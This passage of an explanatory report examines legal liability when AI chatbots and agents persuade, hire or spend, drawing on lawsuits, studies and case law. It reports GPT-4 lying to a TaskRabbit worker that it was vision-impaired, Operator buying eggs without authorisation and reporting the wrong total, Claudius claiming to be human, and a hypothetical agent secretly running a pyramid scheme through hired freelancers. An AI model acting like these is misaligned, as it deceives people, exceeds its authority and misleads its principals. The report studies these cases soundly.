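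| 7–8 | Strict liability for a defective design and for failure to warn | In principle none is needed, though Florida alleges that OpenAI knew or should have known |
| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers | OpenAI knew or should have known |
| 10 | Public nuisance | OpenAI knew or should have known |

Florida is asking for damages, court orders against the practices, and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. The fourth and ninth counts concern children and teenagers and have little to do with the shooting. The other counts could in principle cover the shooting, but for negligence and product liability, Florida will have to show that OpenAI's conduct caused the harm.

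The suit spent part of the summer in federal court until a judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction. It would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The state's motion also cites the break-in at Hugging Face, according to the Argentine newspaper La Nación (*La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*).

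The investigation and the suit both appeared to be unresolved in October 2026. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, mentions the injunction request but no ruling on it and no criminal charges against OpenAI. Uthmeier has promised to push for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes (WFSU News, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026), which may mean he doubts that the existing law is enough.

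The Canadian province of British Columbia has also sued OpenAI over a school shooting. Florida refers in its own complaint to killings in Tumbler Ridge, a town in the province, and alleges that the attacker had extensive conversations with ChatGPT.

### What would have happened without the chatbot

Florida suggests that the two people who died at the university might still be alive if not for ChatGPT. Testing that claim requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The right comparison depends on what the chatbot is supposed to have supplied.

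If the chatbot supplied information, the relevant comparison is with a search engine. Waters's point that the answers were public is relevant but not decisive, because someone who could have found a fact elsewhere might not have looked. Ikner's other searches would be useful evidence, because if he had already found the same facts elsewhere, ChatGPT's answers probably changed little. Investigators say the gun was his stepmother's former service weapon, so his access to it did not depend on ChatGPT.

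If the chatbot encouraged Chail, the alternative might have been silence or a friend who objected, so the order of events is the best available evidence of its effect. He had his plan and his crossbow before he had the chatbot, Sarai, so he would probably have wanted to kill the Queen anyway. But Sarai's replies may have influenced when he went and even where. He booked his train ticket to Windsor on 22 December, the day he asked about going early, and he wrote in his journal that Sarai had said his target would be at a castle. Hilliard made no finding on either point.

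Chat records are often better evidence against the user than against the chatbot. Jack Campbell, the state attorney in Ikner's case, told WPTV that people's conversations with AI often reveal what they were doing and thinking. If a man asks about a crime because he has already decided to commit it, his questions are strong evidence of intent but weak evidence that the answers caused anything. A record in which he hesitated, received a reply and then changed his mind would be much stronger evidence of influence.

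One can also compare the real conversation with one in which the developer had trained the model to refuse or had warned the police. La Nación mentions another Florida case, in which OpenAI alerted the FBI to a man who had used ChatGPT to describe violent plans against his former partner. OpenAI had a chance to intervene that perhaps nobody would have had if the man had kept his plans to himself. Whether it had a similar chance before the university shooting depends on how alarming the messages looked at the time.

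The Florida Attorney General's Office lists several violent people who used ChatGPT, but the list doesn't show that ChatGPT made them violent. Waters says that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every day, and some of them would have become violent without it. A researcher would need to know whether violence is more common among users than among similar people who don't use it. Mass shootings are so rare that researchers might not detect even a real difference.

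### What experiments show about persuasion

Researchers cannot ethically test whether chatbots talk people into murder, but they have measured chatbots' influence on opinions and donations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute.

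In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with either a human or an AI system that was trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI systems included versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

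The human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for all but the randomly recruited workers. The debaters, who chose the proposals, had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect compared with the control group | Additional effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
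| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from the volume of information. It wrote an average of 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and the total number of these claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones. Participants seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false.

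The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Each of 2,888 participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm, or a control chatbot, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude increased it by about 21 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 rated the policy proposals a second time, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

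### From donations and debates to crime

These results are weak evidence about whether a chatbot can talk someone into violence. The participants risked nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and those who donated gave up at most a pound that the researchers had just offered them, for a cause few people object to. A would-be killer risks his freedom or his life and has to overcome a strong moral inhibition. The researchers also instructed their AI systems to persuade, whereas Chail brought the plan to Sarai himself. The AI in the experiments persuaded people largely with factual claims, while the replies Hilliard describes are mostly affection and reassurance.

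But the experiments could also understate the danger. Chail exchanged messages with Sarai for more than three weeks, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the real-world effects of persuasive AI may depend on how often people talk to it. Averages across survey participants are also weak evidence of how a chatbot affects someone who is losing touch with reality. As a hypothetical example, if a chatbot pushed one user in 100,000 toward violence, a study of 6,923 people would probably include no such user, but a population of 100 million users would include 1,000.

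The donation experiment is more relevant to fraud. A fraudster must persuade people to hand over money, and the victims, like the donors, usually believe they are paying for something legitimate. The AI in the experiment needed no payment tool because the participants gave the money themselves. But the researchers had to supply the participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that identity checks on messaging platforms may keep persuasive AI from reaching its intended targets.

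## Agents that hire people for physical tasks

An agent with an account on a labour platform can find and pay people to do what software cannot, such as collect a parcel or look inside a building. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 had got a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

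### The TaskRabbit episode

Boing Boing (2023) joked that anything seemed possible once a bot had money to spend on TaskRabbit. ARC Evals, the research group that ran the test, later published the exchange in *The TaskRabbit example*, which shows how much of the work the researchers did.

The idea of hiring a human came from GPT-4's prompt. The prompt said that GPT-4 could not solve CAPTCHAs and wanted an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. It then told GPT-4 to hire a human to open the account, and supplied a TaskRabbit login, a false name and the details of a debit card with a $250 balance. GPT-4 had no browser, so it typed commands such as "click on Log in", and a researcher carried them out and typed back what the page showed.

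With that help, GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account within minutes. But 2Captcha's login page displayed another CAPTCHA, and GPT-4 proposed delegating it to another copy of itself. A researcher deleted the proposal and inserted a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 sent the worker a screenshot only after that.

GPT-4 made up the lie without being told to hide that it was an AI, although the false name may have prompted it to. The worker accepted the excuse and solved the CAPTCHA, and GPT-4 left a five-star review and a 10% tip. By the time GPT-4 returned to the login page, the CAPTCHA had expired, and the researcher ended the test.

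ARC Evals gave this help on purpose, to explore what slightly better models might do. In later tests, its staff stepped in only to get past the model's refusals. The episode is good evidence that a 2023 model could deceive a stranger in writing, but poor evidence that it could have arranged the errand alone. The researchers had also given GPT-4 the card and the login and told it to get the new account, so it didn't gain any access on its own initiative.

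### RentAHuman

In February 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people. Workers list their location, skills and hourly rate. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, the software acts as the client, searching for workers, booking them and paying them from a digital wallet. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter's attempt to work there.

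An agent's harness can connect to RentAHuman through the Model Context Protocol to post a task. The model outputs a tool call with a title, a description, a price and the number of workers needed, and people apply. The platform holds the money until someone completes the task, then pays them in stablecoins, a kind of digital currency (The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*). Programmers can also post tasks with an access key, and anyone can post them by hand on the website.

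*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers the 303 listings that were publicly visible on 20 February. Software had posted 99 of them, 47 through the Model Context Protocol and 52 with an access key. The median price was $25 per worker. One listing offered $10 for photographs of a glacier with GPS data attached, and another sought a design for a robot's outer shell. Others asked people to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and submit the answer to a web address.

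A listing posted through software may still have been a person's idea. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, which suggests automation. Mehta and Deshkumar also describe an agent called Clawdia that asked someone to bring a soft drink to a man at a door in Barcelona, and they see no sign that a human reviewed the request. But Krook quotes a line from the same listing, "My human David needs someone to meet him". David was going to receive the drink, so he probably knew about the request.

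Mehta and Deshkumar judged some of the listings abusive, including several that offered $12 to $15 for each new email account and one that offered $60 an hour to impersonate somebody in job interviews. Both examples came through the ordinary website, so people probably posted them. Seven simple rules, such as one for listings that move the conversation to another messaging service, flagged 52 listings, and the researchers considered only one of these harmless. These figures are rough, because the researchers' six categories of abuse add up to only 35 listings. They also tested the rules on data they had already studied, so the rules would probably do worse on new listings.

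RentAHuman has many people offering to work but little evidence of completed work. The platform reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, yet 35 of the 37 listings marked as completed in February had no worker recorded as hired. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a listing and sent proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. The Ars Technica reporter earned nothing in two days.

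*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings from 31 May, all but one of them on RentAHuman. The platforms labelled the poster as human in 676 cases and as an agent or bot in 72. Of the 779 listings, 404 were already cancelled. Three quarters of the listings labelled agent or bot required action in the physical world, compared with 45% of those labelled human. But the 72 listings came from only 20 display names, 30 of the listings were for research fieldwork, and nobody had verified the labels. The labels were clearly unreliable in February, when all 99 listings posted by software were labelled "human". Two rival marketplaces were nearly empty. These data don't show how many tasks, if any, people have completed for an agent that chose the task itself.

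### Agents as recruiters and managers

The evidence is better for agents that openly recruit staff for a company. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests agents by having them run real businesses. It signed a three-year lease on a shop at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card (Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026)). Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude.

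Within five minutes, Luna had created profiles on three job and classified-advertising sites, written a job description and uploaded the company's incorporation papers, according to a company blog post quoted in The Indian Express's *AI hiring humans?*. It interviewed applicants by phone, offered jobs to about half of them and hired two. Some applicants didn't realise they were talking to an AI. Felix Johnson, one of the two employees, asked whether he would speak to a human during the process, and Luna said no (SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026)).

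Luna depended heavily on Andon Labs, the company behind it. The founders signed the lease and helped with permits, and the company is the employees' legal employer and guarantees their pay. Luna also made basic mistakes. It forgot to schedule anyone for opening day, though it found an employee at the last minute, and it selected Afghanistan from a menu while trying to hire a painter through TaskRabbit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened in April, so these errors are a poor guide to what newer models would do.

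Andon Labs also put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm (PYMNTS, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, 2026). The café's lead agent advertised for a barista, screened the applications, held phone interviews and made offers, according to Fortune (2026).

Reports emerged in August that Luna had dismissed an employee. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, writes that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* describes a less independent decision. Andon Labs asked Luna to review the employee's record, and Luna suggested a formal warning. It recommended dismissal only after further guidance, so a human intervened at the decisive moment, as in the TaskRabbit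 test.

Research on recruitment software has a similar limit. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review, describes agents that talk with and interview candidates, but notes that this does not show they can be left to make the final hiring decision. Luna's case does show that strangers will work for an agent when a company lends it money and a legal identity.

### A crime in lawful pieces

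Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* is about what happens if an agent recruits people for something illegal. Its central idea is that an agent can split a plan into tasks that each look lawful, so that none of the people it hires knows the whole plan.

In his main example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and leaves it to work. The agent decides on a pyramid scheme, an illegal business that pays its members mainly from the fees of new recruits. It writes a plan and an accounting structure, then hires people on Fiverr, a freelance platform. These workers register a company, set up its finances and organise meetings. Within weeks the scheme is running, and the user, who never wanted to commit a crime, returns and is shocked.

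Registering a company and organising a meeting are both legal, so a freelancer who did only one of these jobs would have little reason to suspect fraud. Krook then asks who committed the guilty act and who had the guilty mind. The table combines his analysis of this case with that of a user who wanted the crime from the start.

| Party | Act | If the user wanted only money | If the user wanted the crime |
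|---|---|---|---|
| User | Prompts the agent | No intent, so not liable | Intent, so liable |
| Developer | Built the agent | No intent, so not liable | No intent, but possibly liable for criminal negligence |
| AI agent | Commits or coordinates the crime | Not liable, because the law does not recognise it as having a mind | Not liable, for the same reason |
| Hired person | Assists | Depends on what they knew | Depends on what they knew or deliberately avoided knowing |

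If the freelancers knew nothing and the user wanted only money, no one can be held responsible. Krook thinks this responsibility gap is unjust to victims and removes any deterrent.

Krook also considers an anonymous user, a group of users, and a chain of agents that give each other instructions. Across the five scenarios he counts 20 possible outcomes, one for each party in each scenario, and finds the party clearly liable in only one. This count exaggerates the problem, because five of the outcomes concern the AI agent, which cannot be liable under current law. Also, there is a liability gap only if every human in a scenario escapes liability, and Krook accepts that the hired people could be liable in all five scenarios if they knew enough.

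### Innocent agents in the law reports

Krook's analysis of the hired people relies on the rule about innocent agents, who carry out a crime without knowing it. In *Saunders and Archer*, an English case from the 1570s, John Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate a little and passed the rest to their young daughter, who died. The wife was not guilty of anything because she didn't know about the poison. Saunders was guilty of murdering his daughter, although he had meant to kill his wife.

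Krook leaves out what happened to Archer, who had advised Saunders to use poison. The judges held that Archer was not an accessory to the murder of Saunders's daughter, because he had agreed to the killing of the wife and Saunders had watched the girl eat the apple without stopping her. Someone who helps to plan one crime is therefore not automatically liable for a different one that the main offender allows to happen. This could also matter to a user whose agent strays from a criminal plan.

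In *R v Cogan and Leak* (1976), Leak made his wife have sex with Cogan against her will. A jury convicted Cogan of rape, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the jury had found that he believed she consented. Under the law at the time, an honest belief was a defence even if it was unreasonable. The court upheld Leak's conviction because he knew that his wife did not consent and had brought the act about. Krook writes incorrectly that Cogan was not charged. The error doesn't weaken Krook's argument, because the case still shows that a person who arranges a crime can be guilty when the person who carries it out is not.

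In the pyramid scheme case, the rule protects a freelancer who registers the company in good faith and shifts responsibility to the user. The user is guilty if they wanted a pyramid scheme, but if they wanted only money, no one is guilty under the rule.

### What *Jogee* changes

Krook also considers a user who asks for one crime and gets a larger one. He writes that the user will be liable for the larger crime if it is of the same kind and the user foresaw it as possible, citing *Chan Wing-siu v The Queen* (1985). Under that decision, someone who joined in one crime and foresaw that a partner might commit another could be guilty of both.

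The UK Supreme Court departed from this rule in *R v Jogee* (2016). It held that foresight is only evidence of intent. An accessory must intend to assist or encourage the further crime, though the intent can be conditional, as when robbers agree to use violence only if someone resists.

Suppose a user asks an agent to run a pyramid scheme, realising that the people it hires might forge bank statements to attract recruits, and one of them knowingly does. Under *Chan Wing-siu*, the user's foresight could have been enough for a conviction. After *Jogee*, the jury has to be sure that the user meant to encourage or assist forgery, even if only in case the scheme needed it. Convicting such a user in England is therefore harder than Krook suggests, and the responsibility gap he describes is somewhat wider.

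However, *Jogee* concerns people who assist or encourage another offender, so it applies most naturally if a human forged the statements. If the agent produced them without human help, there would legally be no other offender. Prosecutors would probably have to argue that the user committed forgery using software, and prove the intent that forgery itself requires.

### Krook's reforms

Krook rejects punishing AI agents. If a court banned one copy of an agent, the user could start another, and banning the whole model would affect every other user of it. He proposes new liability for people and companies instead.

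- **Users** would face strict liability for risks that are common knowledge. Krook compares an agent to a dangerous animal, whose keeper is liable under Britain's Animals Act 1971 if it escapes and hurts someone. He also proposes an offence of knowingly bypassing a model's safeguards.
- **Developers** would face strict liability when their agents cause systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to a society or its infrastructure, as chemical manufacturers do for pollution. Courts could also infer a company's state of mind from its policies and systems, an approach Krook takes from Australian law, so that prosecutors would not need to find one guilty executive.
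- **Hired people** would share the strict liability for commonly known risks. Krook also expects courts to develop a duty to check suspicious instructions, such as a request to accept a huge transfer of money.

The proposal for developers seems the most promising, because a developer can test an agent and change it. Krook recognises problems with the rules for users. An offence of bypassing safeguards could apply to legitimate researchers, and if an agent had never misbehaved before, its user may have had no warning that it was dangerous.

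Strict liability for hired people is the hardest part to defend because they know the least about the plan. In the RentAHuman data from February, they could not tell from the label whether software had posted the job. A duty to question strange requests is more reasonable, but it would not help much if the agent made every task look ordinary.

### How much stands in the way

An agent that hires people still needs a funded account, and in every documented case described here, someone supplied one. ARC Evals provided a debit card, and Andon Labs provided a corporate card and a company. An operator can limit how many people an agent hires by limiting its money. At the median price on RentAHuman, though, $250 would pay for ten tasks, so a limit that seems harmless for shopping could still pay for many errands. The account also leaves a payment record, which may lead the police to the user even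 if none of the workers knows who that is.

Platforms could also check who is hiring. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend accurate labels for listings posted by software and human approval of risky ones. On RentAHuman, the checks seem to fall mainly on the workers. Their profiles can carry verification badges, and 31% of the listings that YeckehZaare examined required them to prove their identity. Several listings that Mehta and Deshkumar considered problematic carried a "certified" badge. Even a strict identity check would confirm only who owns an account, so an agent using its owner's account would pass.

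The people an agent hires may become suspicious. The TaskRabbit worker did and asked the right question, but accepted a false answer. Splitting a plan into small tasks gives each person less to notice, but also involves more people who might ask questions. Some tasks are also hard to disguise. A freelancer can register a company without understanding its business, but whoever explains the pyramid scheme to recruits has to describe how members get paid.

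A vague instruction may also hide what the user wanted. Krook assumes that his user is innocent, whereas a court would have to decide that from the evidence. Someone who hoped for a pyramid scheme could type the same words, "make me lots of money", and later claim to be shocked. Chat records, earlier uses of the agent and any progress reports the user read could help show that the claim is false. The user's later behaviour matters too, because a person who discovers the scheme and keeps collecting the money can no longer say that they didn't know.

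## Agents that can spend money

Buying something online requires even less than hiring someone. A program needs an account with a shop, a way to pay and a delivery address, all of which a person can supply in a few minutes. In 2014 two artists showed that a program can buy things online without a language model.

### The Random Darknet Shopper

The artists Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, who work as !Mediengruppe Bitnik, wrote a program to shop on Agora, a marketplace on the dark web, which ordinary search engines don't index. Agora's sellers offered drugs as well as everyday goods. The artists gave the program $100 in bitcoin each week to buy one item at random, as CNBC's *Robot Buys Ecstacy With Bitcoin, Gets Arrested* (2015) explains. The sellers posted the goods to Kunst Halle St Gallen, a Swiss gallery, which displayed them.

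The program's 13 purchases included Nike trainers, a *Lord of the Rings* e-book collection, a baseball cap with a hidden camera and a scan of a Hungarian passport, which Sophos' *Police seize robot's Darknet shopping, including drugs, jeans and stash can* calls bogus. In November 2014 the gallery received an envelope containing ten ecstasy tablets, which had cost $48. They were in a sealed packet inside a DVD case, as CoinDesk's *Here's How a Dark Market Bot Sent Ecstasy to an Art Gallery* (2014) describes in detail. Vice counts the other 12 purchases as legal, which seems doubtful because Gorton (2015), in *Police release MDMA-buying online art bot without charge*, lists counterfeit clothing and untaxed cigarettes among them.

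On 12 January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed, the St Gallen public prosecutor's office seized the program and its purchases. The authorities had learned of the project from the media. Three months later they returned everything except the tablets, which they had tested and destroyed, and they charged nobody.

According to the artists, the prosecutor wrote in the order that possessing the ecstasy was "a reasonable means for the purpose of sparking public debate". The prosecutor also found that public interest in the questions the work raised outweighed the small risk the drugs posed to others. Thomas Hansjakob, speaking for the St Gallen authorities, told CNBC that nobody could have taken the tablets from the display and that the artists had never intended to sell or consume them.

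None of these reasons depends on a program having chosen the item. They would have applied equally if Weisskopf had bought the tablets herself for the exhibition, and would be little help to someone whose shopping agent bought drugs for use at home. Weisskopf argued that she and Smoljo had never possessed the drugs. The prosecutor seems to have assumed that they did, because otherwise there would have been no possession to justify.

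The artists could hardly have counted on the program buying only legal goods, a possibility that Vice suggests would have made charges difficult. If just one listing in ten was for drugs, 13 random purchases had about a 75% chance (1 − 0.9¹³) of including drugs, and knowingly taking that chance looks a lot like recklessness.

The program could buy ecstasy without being able to distinguish it from trainers. The artists' budget limited it to spending $1,300 over 13 weeks but didn't restrict what it bought, and an illegal purchase cost less than half of one week's budget. The project continued after the seizure. The program ran in exhibition spaces in three countries between 2014 and 2016, according to the Swiss university EPFL.

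### A dozen eggs for $31.43

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser and was then in preview for customers paying $200 a month. He asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, according to his column, which the NZ Herald reprinted.

Fowler gave Operator his address and logged in to his grocery delivery accounts so it could search them. He didn't think about the credit cards saved in those accounts. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but that site had a $20 minimum order, so Operator moved on to Instacart. Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his card company's app alerted him to a purchase.

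The eggs cost $13.19, and fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43. Operator reported a total of $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout page obscured some of the fees. Fowler had asked only for a price and had not authorised any purchase.

OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Futurism, said that Operator "should ask for approval" before submitting an order. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that it was examining why the agent occasionally failed to send confirmations. This reply suggests that the safeguard depended on the model to recognise a purchase and ask. A harness that blocked every checkout page until the user clicked a button would not have relied on the model's judgement, but it would have had to recognise checkout pages on thousands of sites.

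The agent made the purchase using only the logins Fowler had supplied and the cards saved in those accounts. Instacart had no reason to refuse an order from a logged-in customer with a valid card. The only warning came from the card company, after the payment.

### Project Vend

In the first phase of Project Vend, which Anthropic reported in June 2025, the company and Andon Labs tested a longer-running commercial agent by putting a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the agent's instructions, which told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, called Claudius, lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

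Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports better results from the second phase. Anthropic switched to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser and a record of what it had paid for its stock. Anthropic also told Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

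A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and was supposed to stop Claudius from being too generous. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived. But Seymour Cash approved about eight times as many requests to treat customers leniently as it refused, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same weaknesses. This is a reason to doubt that one copy of a model can supervise another's spending.

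Claudius had no payment interface, so a human had to approve each purchase. It could still lose money by giving away stock, issuing refunds or making bad promises. For example, an employee proposed a contract for 400 pounds of onions at 65 cents a pound, under which the shop would pay the difference if the market price rose above that. At $1.30 a pound, the shop would owe $260, and the terms set no limit on the amount. Both agents were ready to proceed until another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 prohibits such contracts. Claudius also offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the shop, well below California's minimum wage.

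These employees were trying to find weaknesses, and so were the Wall Street Journal reporters who later ran their own installation. The reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Ordinary customers would probably try less hard, but a business open to the public has to expect that some people will try hard.

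Andon Labs' later businesses, with different agents and real premises, have had mixed results. The San Francisco shop run by Luna lost about $13,000 early on, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article based on Bloomberg's reporting. Luna estimated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even, and Slashdot's September headline describes it as still losing money fast. In its first week of stocking the Stockholm café, the agent Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff explained that they would probably explode, according to Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

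Purchases like these are wasteful, but they are not dangerous, and Luna's losses were well within its budget.

### Four ways to let an agent pay

An agent can pay with a **saved card**. The user logs in to a shop where a card is already on file, as Fowler did, or gives the agent the card number. The agent fills in the checkout page as a person would, and the shop sends the charge to the card company. The shop may not know that software placed the order. This method works almost anywhere, and the card's limit may be the only cap on spending.

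**A token for one merchant.** OpenAI and the payments company Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol so that an agent could place an order without having the customer's card number. They launched it in September 2025 with Instant Checkout, a feature for buying things inside ChatGPT. A purchase takes four steps:

1. The customer asks for product recommendations, chooses one and selects a payment method at a checkout inside the chat.
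2. Stripe issues a Shared Payment Token, a code that stands in for the card. It works only for that merchant and up to a set amount.
3. ChatGPT sends the order to the merchant, as OpenAI explains in its launch post.
4. The merchant accepts or declines the order, takes payment through its usual provider and ships the goods.

Someone who stole the token could not use it at another shop or spend more than the set amount. In this version the customer also confirms the purchase, so confirmation doesn't depend on the model requesting it.

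The Agentic Commerce Protocol has outlasted ChatGPT's Instant Checkout feature. In March 2026 OpenAI said it was scaling back Instant Checkout to focus on merchants' own sites and integrated services, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Instant Checkout in ChatGPT Reflects Enormous Challenge* (2026). *ACP Agentic Commerce Protocol Explained*, a page from the crypto company Eco, goes further, saying OpenAI retired the feature after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had adopted it. Eco dates the protocol's latest stable version to 17 April 2026, and Stripe still processes the tokens for other agents.

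In American Banker's *Why OpenAI's checkout 'pivot' isn't a retreat from AI payments*, payments consultant Aaron McPherson says AI companies needn't build their own payment connections because agents will soon be able to use websites designed for humans. If he is right, many agents will pay as Operator did, with a card the customer has saved, and the token's limits won't apply.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides a way to prove what the user authorised. The user approves a short statement, called a mandate, of what the agent may buy and on what terms, and the user's device signs it with a cryptographic key. If anyone changes the mandate afterward, the signature no longer matches. The agent presents the mandate when it buys something, so the merchant and the payment company can check that the order fits. The money still moves by card or another ordinary method.

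In April 2026 Google released version 0.2 of AP2, which supports purchases when the user isn't there. Google's example is an agent that buys tickets the moment they go on sale, following instructions the user approved earlier. Google also donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets secure login standards. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, a FIDO working group will review and further develop both AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a tamper-proof log of authorised actions that Google created with Mastercard. So AP2 is an early version of a standard, and merchants don't have to ask for a mandate.

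**A cryptocurrency wallet** is essentially a secret key that controls the money at a public address. A program that holds the key can sign a transfer, and the network carries it out without a bank. The Random Darknet Shopper paid this way, and so do agents on RentAHuman. The method works with any recipient who accepts the currency, without a new standard or a merchant's permission.

### How much can be lost, and how much recovered

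Suppose a user chooses between a card with a $5,000 limit, a payment token for $40, a mandate to buy two tickets at up to $150 each, and a wallet holding $1,000.

| Method | What sets the limit | Largest loss | Chance of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved card | The card's credit limit | $5,000 | Good if the goods never arrive, uncertain if the agent simply bought the wrong thing |
| Token | The amount written into the token | $40 | Similar to the card behind it, with a known merchant to ask for a refund |
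| Mandate | The terms the user signed | $300 | Similar to the payment method behind it, with better evidence of what the user allowed |
| Wallet | The balance | $1,000 | Poor unless the recipient agrees to return the money |

A lower spending limit doesn't always mean a smaller loss. If the user could recover 80% of a bad card payment on average, the expected loss from emptying a $5,000 card would be $1,000, the same as from emptying a $1,000 wallet with no chance of recovery. An agent that can request new $40 tokens without approval could spend $4,000 with 100 of them. Whoever issues the tokens therefore needs to limit their number as well as their size, and anyone who lets a wallet refill automatically needs to limit the refills in the same way.

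A signed mandate can help either the user or the merchant in a dispute. If the user authorized two tickets and the agent bought three, the mandate would show that the agent had exceeded its instructions. If the agent bought two tickets at $150 for a concert the user didn't want to attend, a vaguely worded mandate would help the merchant.

### Who pays under Regulation E

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its implementing rules, Regulation E, protect consumers who lose money through debit cards, bank transfers and payments between individuals. Regulation E would not have decided Fowler's case, because his card was a credit card and those come under separate rules, Regulation Z. It also would not help the office manager's company, because it covers only consumers' accounts.

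Regulation E shifts most of the loss to the bank if a transfer is "unauthorized". According to the text reproduced by Lexaris, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. But it does not count as unauthorized if the consumer "furnished" the access device (a card, code or other means of access to the account) to the person who made the transfer, unless the consumer had told the bank that this person was no longer allowed to make transfers.

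A customer who promptly reports an unauthorised payment made with a stolen debit card generally loses at most $50, but she bears the full cost of a payment that counts as authorised.

If Fowler's saved card had been a debit card and he had asked his bank for the money back, the first difficulty would have been the word "person" in the definition of an unauthorised transfer. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and Operator is neither. The bank could argue that Operator was just a tool and that Fowler therefore made the payment himself, in which case the transfer would not count as unauthorised.

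Fowler could reply that OpenAI made the payment, since it ran the agent and an organisation counts as a person. But then the bank would argue that he had given OpenAI the means of access. Under the regulation's official commentary, if a consumer gives a card to a relative or co-worker who spends more than agreed, the consumer is liable for the full amount until they notify the bank. It would be odd if consumers had more protection when software overspends than when a relative does.

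Fowler's best argument is probably that he never furnished the card. He typed his password into Operator's browser himself, and OpenAI says it doesn't record passwords entered that way. He gave Operator access to a grocery account where the card happened to be saved, and he only wanted a price. The bank would answer that a login that can spend money from his bank account is an "other means of access" to it. Even if Fowler won on that point, he would still have to show that he didn't benefit from the purchase, and he received the eggs.

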